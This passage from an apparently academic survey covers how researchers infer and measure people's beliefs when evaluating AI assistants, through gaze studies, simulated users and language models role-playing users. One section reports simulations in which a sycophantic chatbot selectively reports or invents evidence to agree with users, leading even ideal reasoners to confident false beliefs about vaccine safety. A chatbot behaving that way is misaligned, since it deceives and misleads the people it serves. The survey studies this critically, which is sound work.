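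A third option is to give the players a task that sets the rule for them. The evaluator could pay them to fire as close as possible to a true tilt of 15 degrees, with the line showing the tilt undoubled. Player A would wait until the line showed 30 degrees, while Player B would fire at 15. The evaluator would have to hide the results until the end, because a player who saw them could learn which line position earns the money without learning to judge the tilt. A new goal helps only if it makes the two players act differently in this way. Sending both to a different landing site would not do this if they kept their old rules for correcting tilt.

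Some actions reveal what people believe because people take them to find something out. Zhu and colleagues put their forgetful simulated users, discussed earlier in connection with ASE, in a maze where the user sees an object in a side room and must later turn towards a matching one at a fork. A user with perfect memory looks at the object once. A user with a 40% chance of losing each memory of the object at each step looks for longer, and one with a 70% chance goes back to check. Going back takes time and would be pointless for someone who still remembered the object, so it is good evidence that the user has become unsure.

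Their method keeps a large set of imagined users, each with a forgetting rate and a set of memories. At every step, it gives more weight to those who were likely to act as the observed user did. Because forgetting rates of 40% and 60% lead to similar actions, the weight in one run gathered around both before settling on 40%, the true rate. Across all runs, the average error after 100 steps was under one percentage point. But the researchers had supplied the layout of the maze and the correct form of forgetting, so the method only had to find the rate. A real person might go back because they had forgotten the object, or because they remembered it and wanted to be extra careful.

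### Comparing inferred beliefs with people's answers

Unlike these studies, *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (Kolb and Feigh, 2024) compared inferred beliefs with real people's reports of what they believed. Thirty people played a cooking game with a robot partner in four kitchens, and could see only the area in front of them. Every 30 seconds the game paused, as in SAGAT, and they answered two multiple-choice questions, such as where the closest tomato was or how many more soups the team could make.

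Kolb and Feigh inferred players' beliefs from what they could see instead of what they did. This avoids assumptions about players' goals and policies but requires assumptions about their perception and memory. A program recorded the location of each object that had come into the player's view, as if the player had noticed and remembered everything. It then used this record to answer the same questions as the player.

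The program's answers agreed with the players' answers between 55% and 75% of the time on average, with half a point for near misses on questions about location. Kolb and Feigh do not report how often guessing would have agreed, so these figures are hard to interpret. Before any credit for near misses, random guesses would agree a quarter of the time if every question had four options and half the time if every question had two.

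A more serious problem is that the players' answers matched the truth almost exactly as often as they matched the program's answers. Suppose a player gets 65 of 100 questions right. A program that always predicted the correct answer would match the player 65 times without inferring anything about them. To show that it could detect false beliefs, a program would have to do well on the other 35 questions, by predicting the specific wrong answer the player would choose.

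The game gave the program few chances to do this. Kolb and Feigh think that players soon saw most of the changes that affected the answers, but didn't always remember them. A program that assumes perfect memory can't predict those errors. When the researchers gave the list to the language model GPT-4 instead of their handwritten rules, GPT-4's answers matched the players' about as often or slightly more often. This suggests that the weakness lay in the list and not in how the program reasoned from it. The inferred answers matched the players' 55% to 75% of the time, but that isn't evidence that the method can tell when someone is mistaken.

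The same group later used a simulated house in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026). A person leaves the house tidy, and most of its objects move while the person is out. The person returns and walks through the rooms with a robot following. The robot infers where the person thinks each object is, using its own camera and a guess about the person's route whenever they are out of sight.

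The researchers needed a way to measure the distance between two sets of beliefs about where things are. They call theirs *summed minimum cost by class*, or SMCC. For each class of object, such as mugs, it pairs the locations in one set with the locations in the other so that the total distance is as small as possible. It then adds up the totals:

$$\text{SMCC}(A,B) = \sum_{c} \min_{f} \sum_{o \in A_c} d\big(o, f(o)\big)$$

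$A_c$ contains the objects of class $c$ in the first set, $f$ pairs each with an object of the same class in the second, and $d$ is the straight-line distance between the two locations. Dividing by the number of objects gives an average in metres. If someone has swapped two mugs, the distance is zero, because any mug can be paired with any other. If one of two mugs has moved three metres, the average is 1.5 metres.

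SMCC can measure belief accuracy by comparing the person's belief with the truth. It can also compare the robot's inference with the person's belief, and the average error in that comparison was about 0.36 metres per object. If an evaluator relied on an inferred belief that was 0.36 metres away from the real one, the person's accuracy could look up to 0.36 metres better or worse than it is, by the triangle inequality. SMCC also gives each object a single location, so it can't represent someone who thinks the keys are equally likely to be in the kitchen or the hall.

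The person in the house was also simulated. They noticed every object in view and updated their beliefs by the same rule the robot used to model them. The 0.36 metres therefore measures how well the robot kept track of what the person had seen when its model of the person was correct by design. It provides no evidence about whether real people update their beliefs this way. Kolb and colleagues say that nobody has yet collected real people's answers to such questions in a realistic home or workplace.

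### Looking and knowing

Both Kolb studies assume that people notice everything in view. Eye trackers can record where people look. These recordings are evidence about the observation, which comes one step before the belief in the chain from state to result. They might show that a driver never saw a pedestrian, but they would not distinguish the two lander players, who look at the same line and interpret it differently.

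*Improving Driver Situation Awareness Prediction using Human Visual Sensory and Memory Mechanism* (Zhu, Misu and colleagues, 2021) compared eye movements with SAGAT answers. Forty-four people sat at a steering wheel and followed a driving video, which paused at eight junctions. The screen then showed the junction without vehicles or pedestrians, and people reported where these had been. The simplest rule for predicting their answers counted an object as known if the driver's gaze had stayed within 2.5 degrees of it for more than 120 milliseconds. This rule was right for 54.9% of 1,232 answers, slightly less than the 55.8% that would have been right by always guessing that the driver did not know.

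This understates how useful gaze was, because the result depends on the rule's cut-offs. The researchers also varied the maximum distance between the driver's gaze and the object. Across all these cut-offs, the rule would rank an object the driver knew about above one they didn't know about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers' best model scored 76% on this measure and predicted 72.4% of the answers correctly. It used gaze, features of the objects, and rough models of peripheral vision and short-term memory.

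Much of the improvement came from the features of the objects, such as how clearly they stood out and whether they were about to cross the car's path. Adding these features to a simpler model raised its accuracy from 62.0% to 69.9%. These features are the same for everyone who watches the video, so a model can predict many answers correctly by learning which pedestrians are easy to notice, and still fail to detect that one driver missed a pedestrian whom most people saw. Evaluators need to detect such cases to judge an assistant that warns people about what they have missed.

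Biswas, Gupta and colleagues, in *Modeling Drivers’ Situational Awareness from Eye Gaze for Driving Assistance*, explain why a driver's gaze doesn't reliably show what they have noticed. People can notice a car from the corner of their eye or remember one they saw earlier. They can also look straight at something without noticing it (*inattentional blindness*). In a virtual-reality simulator, 20 drivers pressed a button whenever they noticed a vehicle or pedestrian. A rule that counted an object as noticed if the driver had looked at it in the last ten seconds was right 46.9% of the time, less often than always guessing that the driver had not noticed it (53.0%). A neural network given the driver's recent gaze and the objects' positions was right 72.3% of the time.

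The buttons recorded roughly when a driver noticed something, which occasional pauses can't do. They also gave drivers a reason to look for objects they might otherwise have ignored. Once a driver had pressed the button for an object, the researchers counted it as known, even if the driver later forgot it.

Other gaze studies do not measure what the person knew. For *MAAD*, Gopinath, Rosman and colleagues (2021) recorded where 23 people looked while watching driving videos, then had other people estimate from those recordings what the viewers were aware of. A model trained on such estimates may reproduce the mistakes people make when judging someone else's awareness.

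Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Driver's Situation Awareness in Virtual Driving through Eye Tracking*, calculated awareness scores from the eye movements of 14 drivers. They validated the scores by showing that higher scores correlated with smoother driving (0.67 for the overall score). This may make the scores useful for predicting performance, but it isn't evidence that they measure what drivers know. If an assistant raised the scores and made the driving smoother, an evaluator still couldn't conclude that the drivers had more accurate beliefs about what was on the road.

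## Simulated users with known beliefs

Questions, actions and eye movements all give indirect evidence about a belief. Some researchers avoid this difficulty by using a *simulated user*, a program that takes a person's place in an evaluation. The user's belief is a variable, so researchers can read the exact probability the user assigns to the true state at any moment. Reading the variable avoids the disturbance that a question might cause. Researchers can also run thousands of trials inexpensively and have the same user do the same task with and without help, whereas a person would remember the first attempt.

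The drawback is that the researchers have to decide how the user thinks.

### ASE in a simulated house

Reddy and colleagues simulated users to measure what they couldn't in their 12 participants. Their main test took place on one floor of a 3D model of a house, which they divided into 1,640 states. The user had to reach a randomly chosen goal within 100 steps, and heard about nearby objects along the way.

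The simulated user took the shortest path to the goal, with some randomness. It began by assigning equal probability to all 1,640 states, then updated its belief by Bayes' rule, using a correct map of the house and a correct memory of its own moves. Its one weakness was that it ignored any message that named more than one object. The researchers gave the assistant this update rule, so it could predict exactly what the user would believe after each message.

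Without ASE, the user heard the name of an object picked at random from those in view. In a third condition, the messages themselves were random. Each row of the table covers 100 attempts:

| Messages | Reached the goal | Average steps | Average log-likelihood of the true state | Typical probability of the true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random object in view | 73% | 70.87 | −1.70 | 0.18 |
| Chosen by ASE | 100% | 38.55 | −0.72 | 0.49 |
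| Random messages | 2% | 99.99 | −20.44 | about 1 in 750 million |

The log-likelihood is the same as the log score. Exponentiating it gives the last column, since $e^{-1.70}$ is about 0.18 and $e^{-0.72}$ is about 0.49. These values are geometric means, and individual beliefs may have been far above or below them.

A user who learned nothing would stay at 1 in 1,640, which is a log score of −7.40. The user without ASE did much better, although it mostly heard about walls, floors and ceilings, which are everywhere. ASE named things like showers, paintings and gym equipment, which are visible from only a few places. The random messages left the user far worse off than learning nothing would have, presumably because they named objects that weren't there.

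With ASE, the user always reached the goal, although it typically gave its true state a probability of only about one half. It could still succeed because the right move is often the same in neighbouring positions. The success rate was already at its maximum, so it couldn't have risen even if the user's beliefs had improved further.

The improvement in beliefs was partly guaranteed. When the assistant is certain of the true state, matching the user's belief to its own is the same as maximising the user's log score, so ASE chose messages by the same measure that the researchers used to judge it. Since its predictions of the user's beliefs were exact, its choice at any step could not be worse than picking a random object in view. The experiment could still show how large the improvement was, and whether choosing one message at a time works over a whole journey. It shows that ASE can greatly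 improve the beliefs of a user like this one, but not that people carry a complete map in their heads or remember every step they have taken.

### Longer delays and an unknown user

The picture froze for a quarter of a second at a time in the driving game that people played. Reddy and colleagues used a simulated driver to test freezes of up to 20 time steps, or one second. The driver followed an expert policy and treated every picture as current. ASE again replaced frozen pictures with predicted ones. This improved both the driver's score and the accuracy of its beliefs, especially when the freezes were long. Performance still fell as the freezes got longer, because the assistant's predictions got worse.

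The driver's belief was a bell curve around a single estimate $\mu$ of the state, with a fixed width $\sigma$. Its log score is therefore

$$\ln b(s^*) = \text{constant} - \frac{\lVert s^* - \mu \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

This measures only how far the estimate is from the truth. The simulated driver's confidence never changes, so the simulation can't show whether smoother pictures would make a driver overconfident. The state is also a list of 256 numbers inside a neural network, so it is hard to express an improvement in metres of road.

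In both simulations, the researchers told the assistant how the user would interpret what it saw. They removed this advantage in a simulation of the digit task, where the user was a neural network that had learned to name a digit from the rows of pixels revealed so far. One version of the assistant was built on the wrong assumption that the user processed rows the way the assistant's own network did, which had learned to redraw the whole image. The full version of ASE learned a model of the user from the user's guesses. With enough recorded attempts, the full version helped the user name digits more accurately.

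This is a harder test, because the assistant started with the wrong model of the user and had to correct it. But the model and the user were both recurrent neural networks with 32 hidden units, so the assistant was searching among models of the same kind as the user. A person's way of recognising digits may not resemble any of those models. For this simulation, the researchers reported only how often the user was right, not how accurate its beliefs were.

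### When the assistant and the user share a model

Scientists who infer causes from measurements use the term *inverse crime* for testing a method on data from its own model. A paper titled *The inverse crime* quotes a warning that the program that produces the test data should have no connection to the one that interprets them. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, on a technique that maps the electrical conductivity inside an object, allows such data for a first test, because failure would show that something is wrong with the program. But passing is not enough, and the next test should use data from an independent model.

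For example, suppose the assistant assumes that our visitor knows where the sculpture is, and so mentions it instead of the revolving door. If the researchers build the same assumption into the simulated visitor, the assistant gets a perfect score, however many simulations they run. They would never find out that the message is useless to a visitor who doesn't know where the sculpture is.

In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues measured the problem in automated flight booking. They built three simulated customers from 697 recorded conversations, and a booking system learned a strategy by practising on each one. Strategies earned points for obtaining and confirming the details of a flight, and lost a point for every turn. The crudest customer based each reply only on the system's last move, so it didn't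 keep to a consistent travel plan. The strategy learned from this customer scored 129.9 when tested on it, but only 62.9 with a customer that had a simple goal and memory. For comparison, the best system designed by hand had scored 108.2 with real people.

The same thing can happen with current chatbots. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained an assistant in conversations with a language model that played the user. The assistant's score in such conversations rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but real people preferred its replies to the untrained assistant's only 50.6% of the time. Suh and colleagues suggest testing assistants on simulated users that weren't used in their training. In their experiments, the assistant that did best on unfamiliar simulated users was also the one people preferred, although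 the researchers tested only three assistants with people.

Neither study measured beliefs, but the same check would work for beliefs too. Researchers could keep ASE's assumptions fixed and change the user in the house, so that it forgot some of its moves, misplaced some objects or missed every third message. If the user's beliefs still improved, the result would be more likely to hold for people, whose exact way of thinking is unknown.

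### An ideal reasoner and an agreeable chatbot

Simulated users can also show how an assistant might make beliefs less accurate. *Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever its user says. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether sycophancy could lead even a perfectly logical user to a confident false belief. They cite almost 300 documented cases in which long conversations with chatbots left people convinced of outlandish ideas.

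In one of their examples, the user wants to know whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation they are, and the user starts at 50%. Each conversation has 100 rounds, which go as follows:

1. The user says that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous, choosing between the two with the probabilities in its current belief.
2. The chatbot receives two pieces of evidence, such as news headlines. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to safety and a 40% chance of pointing to danger.
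3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports what the user has just said, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
4. The user updates its belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the reply was impartial.

If vaccines were dangerous, the 60% and 40% would be the other way round. Each reply therefore multiplies or divides the user's odds by 1.5. After $n$ more replies pointing to danger than to safety,

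$$\frac{b(\text{dangerous})}{b(\text{safe})} = 1.5^{\,n}$$

The researchers counted how often the user at any point became at least 99% sure that vaccines were dangerous, which happens when $n$ reaches 12. They ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy, from no sycophantic replies to only sycophantic replies.

A chatbot that makes things up could mislead people without being sycophantic. To separate the two effects, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that sometimes made a random claim, whatever the user had said. The settings are simple enough to calculate the share of users who reach 99% confidence in the falsehood:

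| Share of replies that are not impartial | Sycophantic chatbot | Chatbot that errs at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 31% | 5% |
| 100% | 50% | 23% |

In the simulations, the sycophantic chatbot misled users more often than the random one at every level of sycophancy above zero, and even 10% sycophantic replies made a significant difference.

The reason is that sycophancy amplifies early bad luck. Let $\pi$ be the share of sycophantic replies and $p$ the user's current belief that vaccines are dangerous. The chance that the next reply points to danger is

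$$\pi p + 0.4\,(1-\pi)$$

When half the replies are sycophantic, the chance of a misleading reply exceeds 50% once $p$ is above 60%. Two misleading replies at the start would raise the user's belief in the falsehood to 69%, and later replies would raise it further on average. With random errors, the chance of a misleading reply is $0.5\pi + 0.4(1-\pi)$, which doesn't depend on the user's belief and never exceeds 50%.

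When every reply is sycophantic, about half the users become nearly certain that vaccines are safe and the other half that they are dangerous. The average belief is still 50%, so a study that reported only the average would find no effect. The average Brier score would show the effect, rising from 0.25 at the start to about 0.5.

Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first restricted the chatbot to true evidence. This reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose what to mention. At least one of the two pieces of evidence points to danger 64% of the time, so a user who believes in the danger will hear evidence for it more often than the 40% of the time they would from an impartial chatbot. The second remedy was to warn the user, who then tried to work out how sycophantic the chatbot was while learning about vaccines. This helped a great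 deal, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, the warned user still became certain of the falsehood more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the sycophancy was easier to notice, and the user became certain of the falsehood less often. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) uses a different model and also finds that a rational user can grow more confident without getting closer to the truth.

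Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal user as an upper bound on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot, which seems too strong. Someone who made the mistake of ignoring the chatbot's evidence would stay at 50% and never become certain of the falsehood. Someone who updated half as far after each reply, on the scale of log odds, would need 23 extra replies pointing to danger to become certain, instead of 12. Many people in the delegation study by Biswas and colleagues didn't change their reports at all after seeing new evidence. People can also ask a doctor, which the simulated user can't. The simulation does prove that sycophancy can do harm without errors of reasoning, but its rates don't estimate how often sycophancy harms people.

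### Programs that learn from what participants see

All of these simulations depend on a theory of how users update their beliefs. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) presents SimEvals, a method that doesn't need one. It is for researchers who want to know which explanations of an AI model would help people but can test only a few in a human study.

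For each kind of explanation, the researchers train a machine-learning program on what a participant would see and the correct answers to the study's questions, then test it on new cases. If the program does much better with an explanation than without one, the explanation contains information that helps answer the question. The program isn't meant to think like a person, and the researchers score its answers rather than its beliefs.

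Chen and colleagues compared the programs with people on three questions. The first was what a model would output, and the human results for it came from Hase and Bansal. The second was whether a model's price for a piece of furniture would rise if the furniture were longer. The third was whether someone had trained a model on faulty data, in which an average had replaced some missing values. For the other two questions, they recruited 20 people online for each kind of information.

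| Question | Information | Program correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Furniture price | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Faulty data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
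| | Model's predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

Anchors, SHAP and GAM, like LIME, show what a model's output depends on. For the first two questions, the table gives the program's results after 16 training examples, about as many as people had.

When one kind of information gave the program a large advantage, it usually gave people one too. Only LIME helped with furniture prices, and only SHAP and GAM helped with finding faulty data. A researcher who had used the programs to choose explanations for these two studies would have chosen well. Small differences in the program's accuracy were a less reliable guide to how people would do. The program was slightly less accurate with SHAP than with GAM on furniture prices and equally accurate with both on faulty data, but people's results with the two did not differ significantly on either task.

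The programs were a poor guide to how well people would do. With either SHAP or GAM, the program detected faulty data every time, while people were correct about two thirds of the time. Three questions are also too few to show how often the method would pick the wrong explanation.

Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, tried SimEvals on a real job. Professional analysts had reviewed online purchases for fraud in an earlier study. They saw the details of each purchase and a fraud score from an AI model, and in some conditions also an explanation of the score. The measure was the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lost, so lower is better:

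| Information beyond the purchase | Program | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud score only | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Score and LIME | 10.3% | 11.6% |

None of the explanations significantly improved the program's or the analysts' results. Martin and colleagues see this as early evidence in favour of SimEvals, but it is weak because they tested the program on only 500 purchases in each condition and the uncertainty was large. With the fraud score alone, the program's true loss could plausibly have been anywhere from 4.7% to 12.7%. The averages also don't agree very well, since the program did better with two of the explanations than with the score alone, while the analysts did slightly worse with all three.

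The researchers also checked whether the program flagged the same purchases as the analysts. Given one purchase that an analyst had called fraudulent and one that they hadn't, the program ranked the first as more suspicious between 68% and 73% of the time, depending on the explanation. The original fraud score did about as well, at 70% to 73%. So training a program on everything the analysts saw didn't make it noticeably better than the score at predicting their decisions.

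### Having the information and using it

The gap between the programs and people has a simple form when the measure is the log score. Let $p(s \mid o)$ be the correct probability of state $s$ after observation $o$, and $b(s \mid o)$ the probability that a person gives it. If the person has no other information, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln b(s^* \mid o)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(s^* \mid o)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[D\big(p(\cdot \mid o) \,\|\, b(\cdot \mid o)\big)\big]$$

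The first term on the right is the best score anyone could get from the observation. The second is how much score the person loses by misreading it.

Rosa and Tom got the same information when the phone mentioned the revolving door. A visitor who hears nothing and thinks the two entrances are equally likely has a log score of −0.69. Tom's average of −0.64 is slightly better, but Rosa's −0.73 is worse, so she would have scored better without the message.

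SimEvals estimate something like the first term, since a program with enough training can learn to use most of the available information. The estimate can be too low if the program has seen too few examples. When Chen and colleagues tried a different kind of program on the furniture question with LIME, it got 48% right after 16 examples, no better than guessing, and 99.6% after 64, although the same information was available both times.

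People can miss information because of how a study presents it. In a pilot version of the furniture study, the researchers explained in some detail that a positive importance score for length meant length contributed to a high price. Many participants concluded that a longer item would cost more, which doesn't follow. The researchers then shortened the instructions so that people would learn from feedback instead. A program trained only on the scores would have done equally well with either version. The researchers also found that people struggled when each item had three or more measurements, so they used two.

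A person can also do better than the program, because the equation holds only for someone with no other source of information. A fraud analyst may know that a certain kind of address is often suspicious, and a visitor may recognise the smell of the canteen. So if a program learns nothing from an assistant's messages, people may still learn from them by combining them with what they already know.

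## Language models as simulated users

The simulated users described so far received simple signals, such as the name of an object or a row of pixels. People who use a chatbot read and write ordinary sentences, and no hand-written rule covers every way an explanation might change their beliefs. A language model can play the user because it can read and answer whatever the assistant writes. But unlike the earlier simulated users, it has no variable that holds the user's belief. Researchers have to ask the model for that belief, much as they ask people, and then check whether its answers change the way people's do.

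### Writing the part

Researchers usually describe the user in a prompt that the assistant can't see. The description covers who the user is (the *persona*), what they want, and what they know or wrongly believe.

*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 390 such descriptions, created with the help of a language model. It gives the example of a programmer who gets an error message saying that a module can't be found. The package is installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, which has its own packages. The programmer sees only the error, believes that the package is missing, and asks the assistant to reinstall it. Reinstalling it would not fix the error.

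BASIS tests whether the assistant can work out the user's belief and solve the real problem. GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions scored 13 points higher on average when the researchers told it to infer the user's belief and background first. But the researchers fix the belief when they write the scenario, and nobody asks the simulated programmer afterwards whether the package is installed. The benchmark therefore can't show whether the help corrected the programmer's mistaken belief.

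Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, created simulated users who are supposed to change their minds. Each one resists a proposal on a topic such as healthcare or money. A hidden profile specifies why, such as a firm conviction or a dislike of being pushed, and how much the user trusts the persuader. It also sets rules for the conversation. For example, if the persuader uses the same strategy more than twice without progress, the user permanently stops responding to it. The researchers wrote such rules because language models given only a general instruction to play a person tend to be unrealistically easy to persuade, or stubborn for no clear reason.

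### Reading the belief

The simplest way to measure a simulated user's belief is to ask for a number. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) did this with both people and language models. After each message from an AI persuader, they asked "How much do you agree with the proposition shown?" on a scale from 0 to 100.

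Unlike with a person, researchers can also ask a language model the question in a separate copy of the conversation, so that asking doesn't affect the original.

Liu and colleagues use such a copy, but they don't ask for a number. They add a yes-or-no question and look at the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word:

$$s = p_{\text{yes}} - p_{\text{no}}$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 20%, with the rest going to other words, $s$ is 0.5. One could instead divide $p_{\text{yes}}$ by the sum of the two probabilities, which gives 78%, a belief that can be scored with the log score or Brier score.

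The researchers asked a simulated user whether the persuader understood the user's worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether the user was becoming more open to the proposal. None of these questions concerns a fact the user could be right or wrong about. The researchers note that the answers are the simulated user's reports about itself, and that they haven't tested the method with people.

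These numbers also don't follow the rules of probability very closely. Under Bayes' rule, the order in which someone hears independent pieces of evidence doesn't affect what they end up believing. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that order did affect whether language models would convict a defendant. When weak evidence followed strong evidence, they became much less likely to convict, even when told to use Bayes' rule. So a prompt isn't enough to turn a language model into the ideal reasoner of the sycophancy simulations.

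Moore and colleagues also built a simulated person whose beliefs are stored outside the language model. It has a small network of beliefs, each with a probability. For instance, the belief that short videos reduce attention spans supports the belief that social media make people stupid. A language model splits each message into claims and matches each one to the beliefs it bears on. A fixed rule then adjusts the probabilities, and the language model writes a reply consistent with them. This makes the belief a variable again, but the researchers have to choose the rule.

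### Beliefs that change without any help

A simulated user's answer may change because of what the assistant said, or it may have changed anyway. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, used a guessing game to test how stable a hidden belief is. A language model secretly picked one of ten numbers or named things and answered another model's yes-or-no questions about it. After every turn, the researchers asked the first model, in a separate copy of the conversation, which one it had picked.

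GPT-4o changed its pick on 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with named things. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its pick on 100% and 12%. Almost every game included at least one change, but the changes often didn't show in the conversation. GPT-4o never contradicted itself, because its replies were true of both the old pick and the new one. The picks stayed the same only when the prompt included them. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 14B, to keep its pick. Training reduced the share of turns on which it changed its pick from 37% to 14%, but it still did so at least once in 95% of games.

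The experiment shows that a simulated user can sound consistent without having a stable belief. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Language models can also drift from their personas as a conversation goes on. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a study in which language models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. *SPASM* (2026) measures drift by asking the simulated person about their concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation and again during it, then calculating how much the meaning of the answers has changed. This wouldn't work for beliefs about facts, because a user who has learned something from the assistant should give a different answer.

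Researchers can separate learning from drift with a control conversation. Suppose a language model plays our visitor, who has come in by the north entrance. The model's stated belief in "north" rises from 50% to 75% while the phone gives directions, but also from 50% to 65% during an equally long chat about the weather. The phone then accounts for only 10 of the 25 points. Moore and colleagues used a similar control with human participants, some of whom discussed an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

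Without a control, averaging over many conversations would remove random changes but not drift in one direction. This drift is a particular risk for well-known facts. If a language model simulates a user who is wrong about where the 2016 Olympics took place, its training data probably included the right answer, and its replies may move towards that answer whatever the assistant says. Researchers could prevent this by restating the false belief in the prompt before each turn, but they would then have to decide how much each message should change the belief, which is what they wanted to find out.

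### What people say and how they rate an assistant

Researchers have reached quite different conclusions about how well simulated users match people, partly because they have compared different things: what people say, how they rate an assistant, and what they come to believe. A simulated user can match people well on one of these and poorly on another.

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more favourable studies. The researchers collected 909 conversations in which 107 people got help with maths problems or writing from nine language models. GPT-4o then played the same users. At first its messages were longer and more polite than real ones, so the researchers gave it a profile of each person, with details such as how long their messages were and which mathematical concepts they understood. A language model rated the assistants in the simulated conversations.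 Its ratings correlated with people's own ratings at 0.77 for maths and 0.70 for writing, compared with 0.61 and 0.55 without profiles.

These correlations are for 27 group averages, such as the average rating of one assistant on the hardest maths problems. The correlations suggest that simulated users can help rank assistants, but not that they can predict what a particular person will think. Even when two people used the same assistant to write about the same topic, their ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point out of ten in 42% of cases. The researchers also took each profile from the conversation that GPT-4o was then used to reproduce, which they couldn't do for a new user.

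Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found less encouraging results. They had 451 people and 31 language models play customers of an airline or an online shop, using 165 tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The simulated customers were too cooperative, giving all their information at the start and rarely complaining when the assistant made a mistake. They also rated the assistant too highly. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale. But models whose ratings were closer to people's didn't necessarily behave more like people. Of the 16 models in the main comparison, Claude 3 Haiku came closest to people's ratings and was furthest from their style of communication.

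Simulated users can match people's style and still behave differently. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes simulated players who asked an AI for help with the board game Othello. After the researchers showed them 14 real messages, the similarity of their style to people's rose from 0.88 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. But they still named specific squares more often than people did, and were less likely to write messages that did only one thing. The researchers went back to using real messages for their main test. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found that, in coding and writing tasks, the behaviour of 24 simulated users was much less varied than that of real users.

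Suh and colleagues trained an assistant with a language model role-playing as a user, and it did no better with people than before. They had more success with a simulated user made by further training a language model on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. People chose the assistant trained with this model over the untrained one 58% of the time. Using a larger role-playing model made no significant difference to the assistant, but using a larger model trained on real messages did. The 283 participants chose between replies to their writing requests, so the study measured which assistant they preferred, not whether they learned more or wrote better.

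### Task success and reliance

Two other studies compared what people and simulated users achieved or decided. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks with GPT-4o as the assistant. They had chosen the tasks so that simulated users succeeded half the time overall. People in the United States succeeded 45% of the time overall, but the gap between them and simulated users averaged 15 points across the six levels of difficulty. For example, they succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where simulated users had always failed, and 39% of the time on tasks where simulated users had succeeded 60% of the time.

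Some of this gap would have appeared even if the simulated users had been perfect, because the researchers sorted the tasks by the results of only five simulated attempts. A task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five times. The sorting doesn't explain why the gap was 12 points for speakers of Standard American English but 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, who also succeeded less often (39% against 51%).

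Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tried to reproduce an earlier study, Rel-A.I., using language models. In that study, 50 participants saw the beginning of an AI's answer, worded with more or less certainty, and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. The study reported how often people relied on the AI for each combination of five subjects and three levels of certainty. The best language model's predictions of these 15 rates were off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its predictions of how the subject affected reliance were off by an average of 8.3 points, compared with 4.6 if it had assumed that the subject made no difference.

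Another model, Qwen 72B, put the 15 rates in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but missed them by 31 points on average. This may explain part of the disagreement with SimulatorArena, which also reported rank correlations. A simulated user can have a high rank correlation with people even if all its numbers are far too high or too low. Such a simulated user is acceptable for choosing the better of two assistants, but not for estimating how much an assistant helps. Wang and Hu tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

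### What people come to believe

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of belief change, reported in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the UK to rate, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed with statements about a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. The participants then read three Reddit comments on each topic and answered again. Each of six language models simulated every participant, given the person's background, personality and first answer, along with the same comments.

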